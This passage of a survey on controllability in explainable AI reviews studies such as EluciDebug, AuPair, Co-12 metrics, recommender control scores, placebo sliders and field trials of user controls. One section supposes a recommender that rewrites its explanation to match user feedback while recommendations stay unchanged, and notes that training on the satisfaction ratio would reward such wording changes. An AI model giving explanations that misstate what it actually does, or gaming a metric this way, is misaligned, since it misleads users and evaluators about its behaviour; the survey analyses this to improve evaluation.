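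Her edit was meant to send more mail to sports, but it also had effects she did not ask for. It lowered the probability of "bob" in sports from 0.10 to 0.067, which makes Bob's name stronger evidence for project than before. It also moved some mail out of sports. A message in which "team" is the only word in the model's vocabulary used to go to sports, by 0.55 to 0.40, and now goes to project, by 0.40 to 0.367.

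This happens because the word probabilities in a folder must add up to 1, so a larger share for one word leaves less for the rest. The effect is slight when the vocabulary is large. For example, raising a word from 1% to 2% lowers the others by about a hundredth of their value. But EluciDebug starts with ten words, so each can have a sizeable share. It does put a grey background behind messages whose predicted folder has just changed, which gives Alice a chance to spot the "team" message.

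Corrections stored in the smoothing term also weaken as Alice files more mail, because the real counts grow while her imaginary occurrences stay fixed. If her sports folder doubled to 32 words, four of them "hockey", the word's probability there would fall from 0.433 to 0.326 without her choosing to lower it. EluciDebug prevents this by rescaling the smoothing terms along with the counts. Her smoothing term of 11 for "hockey" would become 22, and the probability would stay at 0.433.

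### The 2015 experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug on 77 people, none of whom had gone beyond an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word controls, which they could improve only by putting messages in the right folder. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

The messages came from online discussion groups about hockey and baseball, which share words such as "player" and "team". The program started with five labelled messages on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. The small number of labels imitates Alice's situation, since the hockey season might end before she has collected enough examples. The many unlabelled messages gave the simpler version a fair chance to catch up.

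On average, people with the full program added 34.5 words, removed 8.2 and adjusted a word's importance 18.3 times. They labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the control group.

The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of messages assigned to a topic that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program finds. A perfect score is 1. Each action raised the score by an average of 0.0034 with the full program and 0.0016 without it, which is the basis for the claim that explanatory debugging is up to twice as efficient. The final scores were 0.85 and 0.77, respectively.

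However, those scores come from models with a restricted vocabulary. The control group's model always used the ten most informative words, while the other group could add as many as they liked. The researchers therefore recalculated the results using every word from the messages each person had labelled, which is closer to how text classifiers usually work. The control group then scored higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.87.

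The ten-word limit kept the explanation short, but the control group had no explanation to read, so the limit restricted their classifier without helping them. A company choosing between EluciDebug and an ordinary classifier would care more about the second comparison, if its users were willing to label 182 messages. The first comparison is more relevant to Alice, who doesn't have 182 hockey messages. Among participants who had taken the same number of actions, the control group never did better than the EluciDebug group with either vocabulary.

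To measure understanding, the researchers showed participants three short training messages about swimming and tennis. Participants then said how the program would classify 12 new messages, and why. A researcher who did not know which version each person had used graded only the reasons, since anyone could guess the right folder. The average score was 15.8 out of 24 with the full program, 52% higher than the 10.4 without it.

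About three-quarters of the gap in scores between the two groups came from words that have no obvious connection to a topic but happened to appear in its training messages. The control group, which saw no explanations, scored 2.8 out of 8 on these words, against 6.8 for people who had used the full program. The control group assumed that the program used sensible words. Knowing about the irrelevant words matters for debugging because a program that relies on them needs fixing.

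The test probably overstates how much the explanations helped, though. People who had used the full program also got a panel of important words for the three training messages, so their score partly reflects how well they could read the panel. Both groups did badly on folder size, the other factor in the model's predictions. Even people who had used the full program averaged only 1.8 out of 8, although every explanation included a chart of folder size.

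The full program also got slightly higher ratings for helpfulness, 4.8 against 4.3 out of 6, and the researchers found no sign that it felt like more work.

### Whether understanding leads to control

The debugging view rests on the assumption that people who understand a system better can also control it better. The 2015 experiment offers some support for this, since people with higher understanding scores tended to end up with more accurate models. But the correlation was weak (0.28) and was calculated across both groups combined. The full program raised both understanding and accuracy, so the two would be correlated across the whole sample even if neither affected the other.

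*Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested the assumption more directly by teaching people how a system works. The system, AuPair, created internet radio stations that listeners could adjust by rating songs, criticising them ("too mellow") or adding rules such as a strong preference for garage rock. It judged artists similar if people described them in similar words, and gave more weight to distinctive words than to common ones. A listener who knew this would ask for "Merseybeat", the sound of 1960s Liverpool, rather than "oldies", which is too common a word to steer the station well.

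Sixty-two people used AuPair at home for five days. All had a 15-minute lesson on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the program chose songs. The researchers tested their understanding with six multiple-choice questions, weighted by confidence, at the beginning and end.

The group that received the extra lesson understood the program better, and still did five days later. People who used AuPair without the lesson showed no significant improvement, but their average rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7.

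The link to control was less clear. Neither the extra lesson nor a person's final understanding predicted how satisfied they were with the music. However, people whose understanding improved most were more likely to find the effort of adjusting the program worthwhile, though this accounted for only 7% of the variation in their answers. They also spent less time on the task. Their greater satisfaction with the music narrowly missed statistical significance.

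These outcomes are people's own judgements, which are hard to avoid when the aim is to match someone's taste. AuPair also had songs by only about 5,300 artists, so a well-chosen adjustment could still produce disappointing music. People might also have learned more because their adjustments had worked, rather than the other way round. The researchers doubt this because people who made more adjustments improved their understanding only if they had taken the extra lesson.

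In 2015, Kulesza and colleagues cited this study as finding a linear correlation between how well users understood the system and how well they could control it. That overstates the result, since the study linked control to how much users' understanding improved, not to the level they reached. The safest conclusion is that a short lesson can teach people how a fairly complex system works. The evidence that this knowledge helps them control it is weak.

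### Small models and users who know the answer

EluciDebug can explain its model both accurately and briefly because the model is simple. It multiplies word probabilities, and a person can read all of them when there are only ten words and two topics. The Enron study used the same family of model with about 6,000 words. Kulesza and colleagues say that how well other models would suit the method "remains an open question".

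CoExplain, introduced in *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), is a recent attempt to go further with neural networks. It approximates the network with a decision tree, lets the user rewrite the tree's rules, and converts the edited tree back into an equivalent network. It can also suggest improvements to the user's rules. In a study with 43 people, those who could edit the rules understood the model better than those who could only read them, and brought it closer to their own views. But explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree is the example Kulesza and colleagues give of sacrificing soundness. CoExplain also works with named attributes such as age or living area, which are far easier to put into rules than image pixels.

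Users' knowledge also limits how well they can debug a model. Almost anyone can tell a message about hockey from one about baseball, so participants in the 2015 experiment could recognise most mistakes at once. The Enron participants were sorting strangers' mail and had to guess what belonged in each folder from the messages already there. They rated their own success at a median of 3 out of 5. The researchers thought uncertainty about the right folders might have lowered that rating, and the same uncertainty prevented them from measuring accuracy objectively.

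The difficulty is greater when the right answer doesn't depend on the user. Before building CoExplain, its designers asked 14 university students to write rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. The students struggled to choose cut-off values, and one wanted to know what a normal resting blood pressure was. Most preferred rules that followed their own reasoning, even though the sample rules they had been given were more accurate. That preference would do no harm in Alice's mail program, but a student can be wrong about what causes heart disease.

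## Controllability as a property of explanations that can be scored

The debugging view requires studies with many users. Kulesza and colleagues needed 77 participants to evaluate a single email program, and a developer with hundreds of possible explanation designs can't repeat that for each one. Many machine learning researchers therefore prefer to split the quality of an explanation into separate properties and measure each one, ideally by computer.

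Nauta and colleagues argue for this approach. They object to treating explainability as something a system either has or lacks, because an explanation can be accurate but far too long, or short and clear but false. They also want numerical scores so that researchers can compare methods and, eventually, train models to be easier to explain. They cite a worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the model truthfully.

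### One property out of twelve

Their list is called Co-12, after the first two letters of each property's name. It has three groups:

- **Content:** correctness, completeness, consistency (identical inputs get identical explanations), continuity (similar inputs get similar ones), contrastivity (the explanation shows why this output and not another) and covariate complexity (how hard the features in it are to understand).
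- **Presentation:** compactness, composition (format and organisation) and confidence (whether it includes probabilities).
- **User:** context (relevance to the person's needs), coherence (agreement with what people already know or believe) and controllability.

An explanation is controllable if the user can influence it. Controllability is on the list because explaining is a social activity in which the listener can usually object or ask for more. It applies to explanations given in conversation, interactive displays, and methods that let people correct an explanation or teach the system to produce better ones. Technical settings, such as a limit on an explanation's length, don't count as a way of evaluating controllability.

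Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020 to see how researchers evaluate these properties. They found 606 papers and kept the 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated a way of explaining a machine learning model. Among the 312 that introduced a new method, a third offered only examples as evidence that their explanations were good, 58% measured some property, and 22% ran a user study.

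Only two of the 361 papers quantified controllability. Authors usually argued that an interactive format was better, or showed an example. In *Towards Controllable Explanation Generation for Recommender Systems via Neural Template*, Li, Chen and Zhang (2020) asked people whether the explanations were helpful, but demonstrated controllability with a case study and an online demo. Nauta and colleagues also list seven kinds of measurement from user studies, such as having people guess a model's output, but link none of them to controllability.

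The search left out the main human-computer interaction conferences, including the one that published the 2015 email experiment. The count therefore shows only that machine learning researchers rarely measured controllability.

### Scoring an explanation after feedback

Nauta and colleagues call the measure they found in the two papers Human Feedback Impact. An evaluator scores the explanations, lets people give feedback, then scores the new explanations in the same way and reports the improvement. Scoring requires a standard for a good explanation, and what the measure means depends largely on that standard.

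*Towards Explainable Conversational Recommendation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a recommender that gives a one-sentence reason for each suggestion. The user replies by naming concepts they like or dislike, such as "documentary", and the program tries again, for up to five rounds.

Chen and colleagues simulated the users in the main experiment. They took reviews from Amazon and Yelp and treated the reviewed product or restaurant as what the customer wanted, and the first sentence of the review as the ideal explanation. If the program's explanation contained an irrelevant concept, the simulated user rejected it. If the explanation contained a concept similar to one in the ideal sentence, the user supplied the right one.

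On electronics reviews, the program's explanations scored 19.88 on ROUGE-L after five rounds, while the better of two existing methods the researchers had adapted for comparison scored 14.74. ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

A customer's review describes a product, not how a recommender works, so this score measures coherence at least as much as control, which is why Nauta and colleagues list Human Feedback Impact under both properties. The simulated feedback also came from the same sentence used for scoring, so a program could gain points by repeating the words it had just received.

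Chen and colleagues proposed another measure that needs no ideal sentence, the concept-level feedback satisfaction ratio. A concept the user likes is satisfied if it appears in the new explanation, and a concept the user dislikes is satisfied if it has gone. The ratio is the share of concepts that are satisfied:

Satisfaction ratio = (liked concepts present + disliked concepts absent) / all concepts in the feedback

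Suppose a user asks for "thriller" and "heist" and rejects "documentary" and "war". The next explanation reads "a tense thriller set during the war". It includes "thriller" and omits "documentary", but it lacks "heist" and still mentions "war". The explanation satisfies two of the user's four requests, so the ratio is 0.5. The calculation does not depend on which film the program recommended.

The paper's own results show that the ratio can diverge widely from the quality of the recommendations. The program uses feedback both to adjust the general model, which all users share, and to compare concepts and items directly with what the user has just said. The table gives results on electronics for versions that use feedback in one or both of these ways. The hit ratio is how often the program's top choice, out of 256 candidates, was the product the customer had reviewed.

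| Version of the program | Feedback | Satisfaction ratio | Hit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model only | Likes and dislikes | 0.38 | 0.272 |
| Direct comparison only | Likes and dislikes | 1.00 | 0.230 |
| Both parts | Dislikes only | 0.99 | 0.272 |
| Both parts | Likes only | 0.93 | 0.406 |
| Both parts | Likes and dislikes | 0.94 | 0.448 |

The version with a perfect satisfaction ratio made the worst recommendations. It applied the latest feedback exactly and ignored all the other information it had about the customer's tastes. Two other versions found the right product equally often, although one had a ratio of 0.38 and the other 0.99. A program can easily drop an unwanted word from a sentence, so doing this is weak evidence that it has interpreted the request correctly.

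### Counting what it costs to change a recommendation

A measure can instead use the recommendations themselves. *User-Controllable Recommendation via Counterfactual Retrospective and Prospective Explanations* (Tan, Ge and colleagues, 2023) starts from explanations that name the past actions behind a recommendation. The program tells the user that it suggested a film because they had watched certain others, and that revoking those viewings will stop it from suggesting the film. Revoking them changes the user's record and the recommendations, but not the model's parameters.

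The researchers define two scores. The complexity of controllability is the share of the user's history that has to go:

Complexity = past actions revoked / past actions the system considers

The accuracy of controllability compares D, the set of items that dropped off the list of recommendations, with U, the set of items the user wanted to remove:

Accuracy = |D ∩ U| / |D ∪ U|

The top of the fraction counts the items in both sets, and the bottom counts the items in either. For example, a user with 50 viewings on record wants to remove one horror film. The explanation names two viewings. When the user revokes them, the horror film disappears, but so does a comedy the user wanted to keep. Complexity is 2/50, or 4%, and accuracy is 1/2, or 50%. A good control has low complexity and high accuracy.

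Finding the best actions to revoke is hard because a history of 100 items has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets. Tan and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It tries removing each past action and keeps the removal that most lowers the unwanted item's score while preserving the scores of other items. It repeats this until the unwanted item leaves the list.

They tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen users from each of two datasets, against two simpler strategies: revoking actions at random, and revoking whatever most resembled the unwanted item. These are the results for film ratings with one of their two recommenders:

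| Strategy | Complexity, list of 3 | Accuracy, list of 3 | Complexity, list of 10 | Accuracy, list of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.3% | 55.6% | 32.3% | 24.3% |
| Most similar | 10.2% | 58.2% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Greedy search | 5.0% | 76.8% | 4.7% | 48.0% |

The greedy search is clearly better, but control is still rather imprecise. With ten recommendations, an accuracy of 48% means that a user who gets rid of one film also loses, on average, at least one other. The other recommender did worse on Yelp data, where users would have had to give up about a fifth of their history and accuracy on the longer list was 37%.

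These scores have an advantage over the satisfaction ratio because the evaluator has to rerun the recommender after the edit. If nothing drops off the recommendation list, accuracy is zero, however much the explanation has changed. However, the evaluator needs access to a working system.

These scores also leave a lot out. Accuracy doesn't measure what replaces the unwanted item, so a control that swaps one horror film for another can score 100%. Complexity measures the number of actions but not what they mean to the user, who may have to disown two favourite films to remove a bad suggestion. No people took part, so the scores describe what would happen if users followed the program's advice exactly.

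Tan and colleagues also simulated users who see how their latest choice will change future recommendations and can revoke it. They hid the next 20 items in each person's history, and the simulated user revoked the choice if none of the newly recommended items was among those 20. For users who revoked, the share of cases in which the top ten films included the correct next one rose from 20.0% to 21.0%. Revoking the latest choice for everyone lowered it from 22.7% to 19.1%. The gain is small, and it depends on simulated users knowing what they will watch next.

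### Asking people whether they feel in control

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define controllability as a perception, so the obvious way to measure it is to ask users. Researchers might have users rate their agreement with several statements, such as "I could get the system to do what I wanted" (an invented example), and average the ratings. A questionnaire like this works with almost any system and requires no access to the model. It can also reveal that users haven't noticed a working control, which the automatic scores can't.

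Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list several questionnaires for trust and understanding but none for controllability. Their two measures of controllability are the satisfaction ratio, which does not require asking users how they feel, and the extent to which a user can produce certain outcomes, which concerns actual control.

Their framework also makes it hard to compare perceived and actual control. It builds on an older framework for recommender systems, which links a system's objective features to people's perceptions and experiences so that researchers can trace the effects statistically. The new version includes fourteen properties of the model, the explanation method and the explanation itself, but none covers whether a control works. A study could therefore follow the framework closely and find that people felt in control without checking whether they were.

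In their 2025 workshop paper *Toward Operationalizing a Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Recommender Systems Explanations*, Wardatzky, Inel and Bernstein warn that the form of a question can affect the result. Asking people how much an explanation improved their understanding may give a different answer from testing their understanding before and after they see it. The same should hold for control, where an evaluator could ask people whether they feel able to stop war films from appearing, or ask them to do it and then check their recommendations.

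The study setting also matters, because a mock-up can show how a control feels to use but may have no model behind it for users to correct. In an earlier survey of 1,012 papers on explanations in recommender systems, Wardatzky and colleagues noted that the user-focused papers often tested simulated recommendations and explanations.

### Explanations that obey while the model stays the same

Suppose a user tells a film recommender that they don't want documentaries. The program keeps the same documentary at the top of the list, but a language model rewrites the explanation, which now promises "a gripping story of courage in battle". The user has influenced the explanation, so by Nauta and colleagues' key question the program is controllable. The measures would treat it very differently:

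| Measure | What the evaluator compares | Likely result for this program |
|---|---|---|
| Human Feedback Impact | Quality of explanations before and after feedback | Good, if the standard is what the user wants to read |
| Satisfaction ratio | Words in the explanation and words in the feedback | Perfect |
| Questionnaire | Users' ratings of their own control | Good until they start watching |
| Accuracy of controllability | Items removed and items the user wanted removed | Zero |

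This weakness would matter more if researchers used the scores for training, as Nauta and colleagues hope they will with measures of explanation quality in general. Training a model only to raise its satisfaction ratio would reward it for changing its wording but not its recommendations. Chen and colleagues' program partly guards against this, because it has to build each explanation around a concept from the item's reviews, and feedback affects its recommendations as well as its wording. But the ratio would not show whether a program lacked these safeguards.

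Defenders of the approach can reply that controllability should be interpreted alongside other measures. Nauta and colleagues recommend choosing several measures that together cover as many of the twelve properties as possible. They also insist on testing correctness, their term for faithfulness, separately from whether an explanation seems reasonable. The rewritten explanation would fail such a test because the program did not choose the film for the reason the explanation now gives.

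The version of Alice's email program whose sliders change only the word list shows how the test would work. Alice raises the slider for "hockey", and the list now ranks it as the most important word in Bob's message. An evaluator then deletes "hockey" from the message and reruns the program. The prediction barely changes, whereas deleting "Bob" changes it completely, so the edited list is false. The evaluator has to run the test after Alice's edit because the original list may have been accurate.

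Combining the two properties gives a much stronger test than either alone. If an explanation is faithful both before and after an edit but gives a word a different weight afterwards, the model must have changed. This only works if both explanations cover the same words. If Alice only hides common words from the list, both versions can be true of an unchanged model.

So the reply succeeds in principle, but few researchers evaluate explanations this way. Among the papers that introduced a method and measured anything, most measured only one or two of the twelve properties. Seventy-three measured only one, often coherence.

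Treating correctness as one score among twelve also causes a problem. People tend to edit an explanation so that it seems more reasonable to them, which raises its coherence. An edit that doesn't change the model could therefore improve the scores for controllability and coherence and lower only the score for correctness. Nauta and colleagues accept trade-offs between properties if researchers justify them, but it is hard to see what could justify this one in an explanation that people are supposed to correct. It is better to treat correctness as a condition that an explanation must meet before its controllability counts.

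### When the explanation is part of the model

In some models, editing the explanation necessarily changes the model too. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) applies the twelve properties to one such family. A part-prototype classifier learns a set of typical parts, such as a red beak or a long tail, and checks whether patches of a new image resemble them. The parts it finds determine the class, through either a weighted sum or a decision tree, and also serve as the explanation.

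If a user switches off a prototype, the classifier can no longer use it. Someone who sees that a model relies on the background, for example, could remove the prototypes that respond to it. Nauta and Seifert propose measuring the effect with Human Feedback Impact, which they broaden to cover the model's accuracy as well as the quality of the explanation. A change of wording alone would then no longer raise the score. These are proposals rather than results, and the existing models they review are static, so users cannot alter them.

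Even here, controllability depends on other properties. The classifier represents a prototype as a list of numbers, and a separate step, which can go wrong, turns it into a picture for users. Nauta and Seifert cite a study of ProtoTree, a classifier of this kind that had learned to recognise birds. With the original method of drawing the pictures, 35% of the prototypes did not overlap with the bird at all, compared with 0.5% with a more precise method. If the more precise pictures are right, a user who relied on the original ones and switched off every prototype that seemed to show only background would have discarded about a third of the prototypes, nearly always by mistake.

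Earlier work found that more than 200 prototypes in ProtoPNet, another of these classifiers, were identical or looked alike. Switching off one of them might achieve little if its near-duplicates remained. An evaluator who scored only whether the switch worked would miss this redundancy, but could detect it by also measuring compactness.

### How common scoring is now

Nauta and colleagues' count of two papers in 361 ends in 2020, and it is uncertain how much has changed since. In 2023, Tan and colleagues still described quantitative evaluation of controllability as often overlooked, at least for recommenders. In 2025, Wardatzky and colleagues added four properties to the framework of Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues but proposed no new score for controllability. The four properties are how many recommendations the system can explain, and how diverse, recent and popular the contents of its explanations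 are.

They also looked at software that researchers use to compare explanation methods automatically. Nearly all of it evaluates only which reasons a method selects and how it selects them. One recent exception also assesses the wording, but none of the software evaluates the later stage, where controllability becomes relevant.

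## The case that people rarely use such controls and gain little from them

These views give reasons to build controls, but not evidence that people will use them. Much of the evidence that people won't comes from researchers who built such systems and hoped for better results. This evidence supports three objections: few people look at the explanations, many don't want the work of correcting a system, and a control can please people even if it does nothing.

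### Few people look

In the field trial of the first version of Tutor, the University of Sydney's teaching software, 113 students registered. According to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*, 29% of them explored how the program adapted its pages, and 27% of those checked what it had included or left out. That is about nine people, or 8% of those who registered.

The design may have been partly to blame. Tutor showed where it had left text out but not what the text was, and some students didn't realise that they could change their answers at any time. The researchers tried to fix these problems in Tutor2, but its users couldn't scrutinise the adaptation effectively either, so the researchers completely redesigned the explanation for Tutor3.

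The worksheet from the five-person study of Tutor3 would suit many other adaptive systems. All participants answer as a fictitious student, Fred, so they should all see the same adapted page, and the researchers know the right answer to each question. Participants receive the worksheet one page at a time, so they can't look ahead. Three tasks cover each basic issue, which makes lucky guesses and partial understanding easier to spot.

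| What the worksheet tests | Sample task | Result for the five participants |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what drives the adaptation | Say where Tutor gets its information about Fred | All knew that it used the profile answers |
| Knowing that control is possible | Say whether Fred can influence the adaptation, and how | Three were wrong or unsure |
| Finding the explanation | Find out whether Tutor adapted this page | One did so unaided |
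| Reading the explanation | Identify any text that Tutor left out because of Fred's answer | Four could, at least in part, once they had the explanation; the other learned later |
| Predicting a change | Write how a sentence would read if Fred wanted to revise | Two did not use the explanation to work it out |
| Making a change | Change Fred's answer to "revise" | Four succeeded |

The doubts about control are surprising because participants had just filled in the profile on a screen with a message that they could change it at any time. The researchers concluded that scrutability is quite difficult to support. They suggested a short tutorial but noted that it would help only if students did it.

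People also paid little attention to explanations in a more recent study of home heating. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues installed smart radiator valves in ten homes for seven weeks (*A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, 2024). An app called Squid learned how the residents balanced warmth against the price of energy, which changed every half hour. Each model was just a straight line, set by the temperature people would choose if energy were free and how much that temperature should fall as the price rose.

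After the first phase of about three weeks, participants ranked six parts of the app from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used). Everyone gave 6 to the panel for changing the temperature. The screen that explained the models came last, with an average of 1.46. It had no controls, and users could reach it only through a link on another page. Parts with controls ranked above parts that only gave information, and prominent parts ranked above less visible ones. The low score may therefore reflect the design as much as a lack of curiosity. One participant, Isaad, dismissed a chart of the model on another page because it didn't prompt him to do anything.

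Evidence from a much larger service, ChatGPT, is less direct. ChatGPT saves details about its users as "memories" for use in later conversations. In early 2026, OpenAI told users on its help page, "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched the messages behind 2,050 memories for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases, or 4%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memory updates. ChatGPT saved the rest automatically. These figures show how often users ask ChatGPT to save a memory, not how many users later view or edit their saved memories. But they mean that users who never check their memories rely on a record they mostly did not ask for.

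### Low use and low interest

People may leave a control alone because they don't know it exists. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online*, Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) asked 75 people which of 35 settings existed on Facebook. Eleven did not, and about half the participants did no better than chance. The researchers then asked 36 people to find real settings, and all of them struggled to find at least one. However, 94% of the same people changed something when given a guided tour of the settings.

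These settings controlled a feed but did not explain it, and people may be more willing to change a setting when a researcher shows it to them. Still, far fewer people would have changed anything on the tour if lack of interest were the main obstacle.

Prompts seem to help a little. *Behavioural insights to empower social media users*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, reports on online trials of messages that encouraged people to check their content settings. Ofcom compared four such treatments with a control group. When the message stressed how easy the settings were to change, 23% of people checked them, compared with 17% when it stressed a sense of control. When the message appeared after people had engaged with sensitive content, 21% checked, compared with 18% when it appeared before. Ofcom considers the differences more reliable than the percentages, because an online experiment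 can't fully reproduce real behaviour. Even so, most people in these groups did not check their settings when prompted.

Companies can also have reasons to keep use of these controls low. *Measuring Risk* (2026), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describes internal documents from Meta and TikTok. Meta accurately predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional "take a break" feature. TikTok's leadership initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%. These tools address screen time, not personalisation, but a company that profits from attention has a similar reason to hide an option that makes its feed less absorbing.

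The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer one such control, a version of their recommendations that doesn't depend on profiling. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram users had trouble finding this option and saving it permanently. The District Court of Amsterdam ruled on 2 October 2025, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). Meta appealed, but it made the required changes for Dutch users in January 2026. The number of people who used the option before those changes is therefore weak evidence of how many wanted it.

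### Controls for rare occasions

Even a well-placed control may go unused for months. Scrutinising a system distracts people from what they are trying to do, so they will usually bother only when something seems wrong. Designers should therefore expect low average use, but they should also make the tools very easy to find and use, because someone who opens an explanation once a year has had no practice and won't remember a tutorial. Tutor3 did not meet this standard because its link was hard to find.

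The heating study offers some support for this argument. In its second phase, McAreavey and colleagues simulated cyberattacks that corrupted either what Squid had learned or the energy prices it used. Participants could undo corrupted learning by resetting the affected profile. The average number of single-profile resets rose from 0.7 in the first phase to 6.1 in the second, and some people used the explanations to work out whether an attack had happened. But the researchers had warned them about the attacks and taught them how to respond. The study shows that people can use a rarely needed control, but it doesn't show that they would notice the need for it themselves.

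If people are entitled to correct what a system holds about them, as Kay argues, that right can matter even if few use it. But this doesn't support the claim that controls improve systems. If Alice never touches the sliders in her mail program, it will file her messages as badly as one without sliders. When many people share a model, though, one person who finds and fixes a fault can help everyone else, so low use is less of a problem, provided somebody is willing to do the work.

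### Many users do not want the job

Professionals who understand an explanation may still not try to correct the model. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They work in teams that spend five to ten minutes on each case. The county was introducing a model that scores each case from 1 to 20 by how likely the child is to leave home for care within two years. The model is a form of linear regression trained on 461 factors, such as the child's age and past referrals.

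Thirteen screeners tried Sibyl, a tool with several displays explaining the score, on cases with synthetic data. They found the list of factors that raised or lowered the score helpful in 91.8% of 73 case analyses. The "sandbox", which let them change factors and see how the score would respond, was helpful in only 16.4%. They never listed the display of each factor's general importance to the model as helpful.

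Zytek and colleagues saw no evidence of screeners trying to correct errors in the model's logic, and suggest several reasons. Screeners had no time to review the model's quality. They were already analysing every case thoroughly and treated the score as an extra flag. They were uneasy about the model, so when they thought it was wrong about a case, they tended to disregard it altogether. Disregarding the model may be safest for the child concerned, but it leaves the error in place for later cases.

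However, the displays gave screeners no way to edit the model. The sandbox only showed what the score would have been with different facts. Some participants did question the model's reasoning. One noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had substantially lowered a child's risk score and couldn't imagine why missing dates would be protective. If the tool had included a button for reporting such oddities, the researchers might have seen some attempts at correction.

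Screeners in the collaboration thought the sandbox would be more useful for supervisors reviewing predictions and decisions afterwards. County officials said that a display of similar past cases, which the researchers had dropped from the study, could help them investigate unusual predictions. Reviews like these are a more realistic time to correct a shared model than the few minutes in which a team decides whether to investigate a family.

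Control can be unwelcome even when people have plenty of time. Jameson (2005), in *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals*, lists controllability among the goals of adaptive systems, alongside goals such as privacy and unobtrusiveness, and warns that solving one usability problem may worsen another. If Alice's mail program asked for her approval before moving each message, she would have complete control over her folders, but answering the questions might take longer than filing the messages herself. Jameson wants designers to anticipate such drawbacks, as drug developers consider side effects. He adds that the best balance can differ sharply between people and situations, so a system may need to offer different forms of control.

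People who ignore the official controls may still want to influence a system. In interviews for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), users of personalised feeds described adjusting how long they looked at a post, liking posts and refreshing the page to shape what they saw next. Twelve had left a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or stopped matching their interests. One described taking a break as a way to "let the recommendation system cool down". People can use these methods without finding a settings page, but the methods are imprecise. One user watched a couple of videos about OpenAI and then got a flood of material about AI, with no obvious way to indicate that two videos were enough.

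Other users may want to challenge a system but need help to do it. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020) studied how everyday users imagine a system in which they could influence automated decisions. These users needed substantial support from the platform, including representation and help making their case. A slider provides neither, so its low use is weak evidence that people are content to leave decisions to the system.

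### Controls that please people without working

According to the placebo objection, controls can make people happier even if they don't work. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues made this case in *The Illusion of Control* (2018), which combined interviews with an online study. Participants viewed a Twitter feed, ten posts at a time, with a slider that supposedly adjusted the popularity of the posts. For some viewings the slider worked, and for others it selected posts at random. People were more satisfied with their feed when they had a slider, whether it worked or not. The random slider raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale compared with no slider.

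Participants often blamed themselves when the feed didn't match their expectations, even if the slider was random. The researchers also found that using the existing controls on people's own social media feeds made little difference to their satisfaction. Users often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want.

If a random slider can please people, their satisfaction is no evidence that a control works, and a company could even decide not to build a real one. But the size of the effect is in doubt. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 762 US adults from a national probability sample. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working popularity slider, a random slider, no control, or a button that only swapped the first two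 threads.

In the 2025 experiment, the effect almost disappeared. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups, equivalent to about 0.13 of a point on a seven-point scale, was between people with a working slider and people with a shuffled feed and no slider. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the random slider in the 2018 study may have been useful because moving it gave people more to read. Those who left it alone saw only ten posts. In 2025, participants could see more posts by scrolling.

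In the same experiment, only about 30% of the people who had a slider used it, although it was visible beside the feed. Using the random slider raised the estimated probability of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and satisfaction rose slightly as a result. People who had a slider but didn't use it were no more satisfied than people without one. In follow-up tests with 123 Twitter users who browsed their own feeds, people used the sliders in 60% to 67% of sessions. Most participants in the main experiment had seen posts on general topics, so they may have had less reason to adjust anything.

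Psychological research gives another reason to doubt a strong placebo effect. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 people, in which choosing between equivalent options, such as lottery tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they preferred. The comparison with feeds is imperfect because people may expect a slider marked "popularity" to have an effect, while someone choosing a lottery ticket may know that the odds are equal.

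Auditors can test directly whether a control is a placebo. The DSA requires large platforms to undergo independent audits. YouTube's auditors, from the accounting firm EY, said they had compared its recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the options had an effect. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), an analysis of several of these audits, argues that they overlook how users experience the controls. An auditor can confirm that a setting works without learning whether users can find it.

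## Whether people can find a model's faults by reading its explanations

Even with a working control, people can't correct a fault they haven't noticed. The competing views depend to very different degrees on people noticing faults. Kay's view depends on it least, because people reading their own user model are checking statements about themselves. The people who tried Balog and colleagues' film recommender had little trouble rejecting sentences that misdescribed their tastes. The debugging view depends on it most, because people must notice that a model is reasoning badly, sometimes while its outputs still look right. Many automatic scores for controllability don't test whether people notice faults, because they start from a simulated user who already knows what is wrong.

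### Planting a fault on purpose

To test whether explanations reveal faults, researchers need a model with a known fault, so the standard method is to plant one. They alter the training data, check that the model relies on the alteration, show people its outputs with explanations, and count how many people notice the fault.

The planted fault is usually a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the real world. For example, researchers might add a hospital's tag to every X-ray of a young child's hand. A model that estimates age from X-rays can then score well by using the tag instead of the bones.

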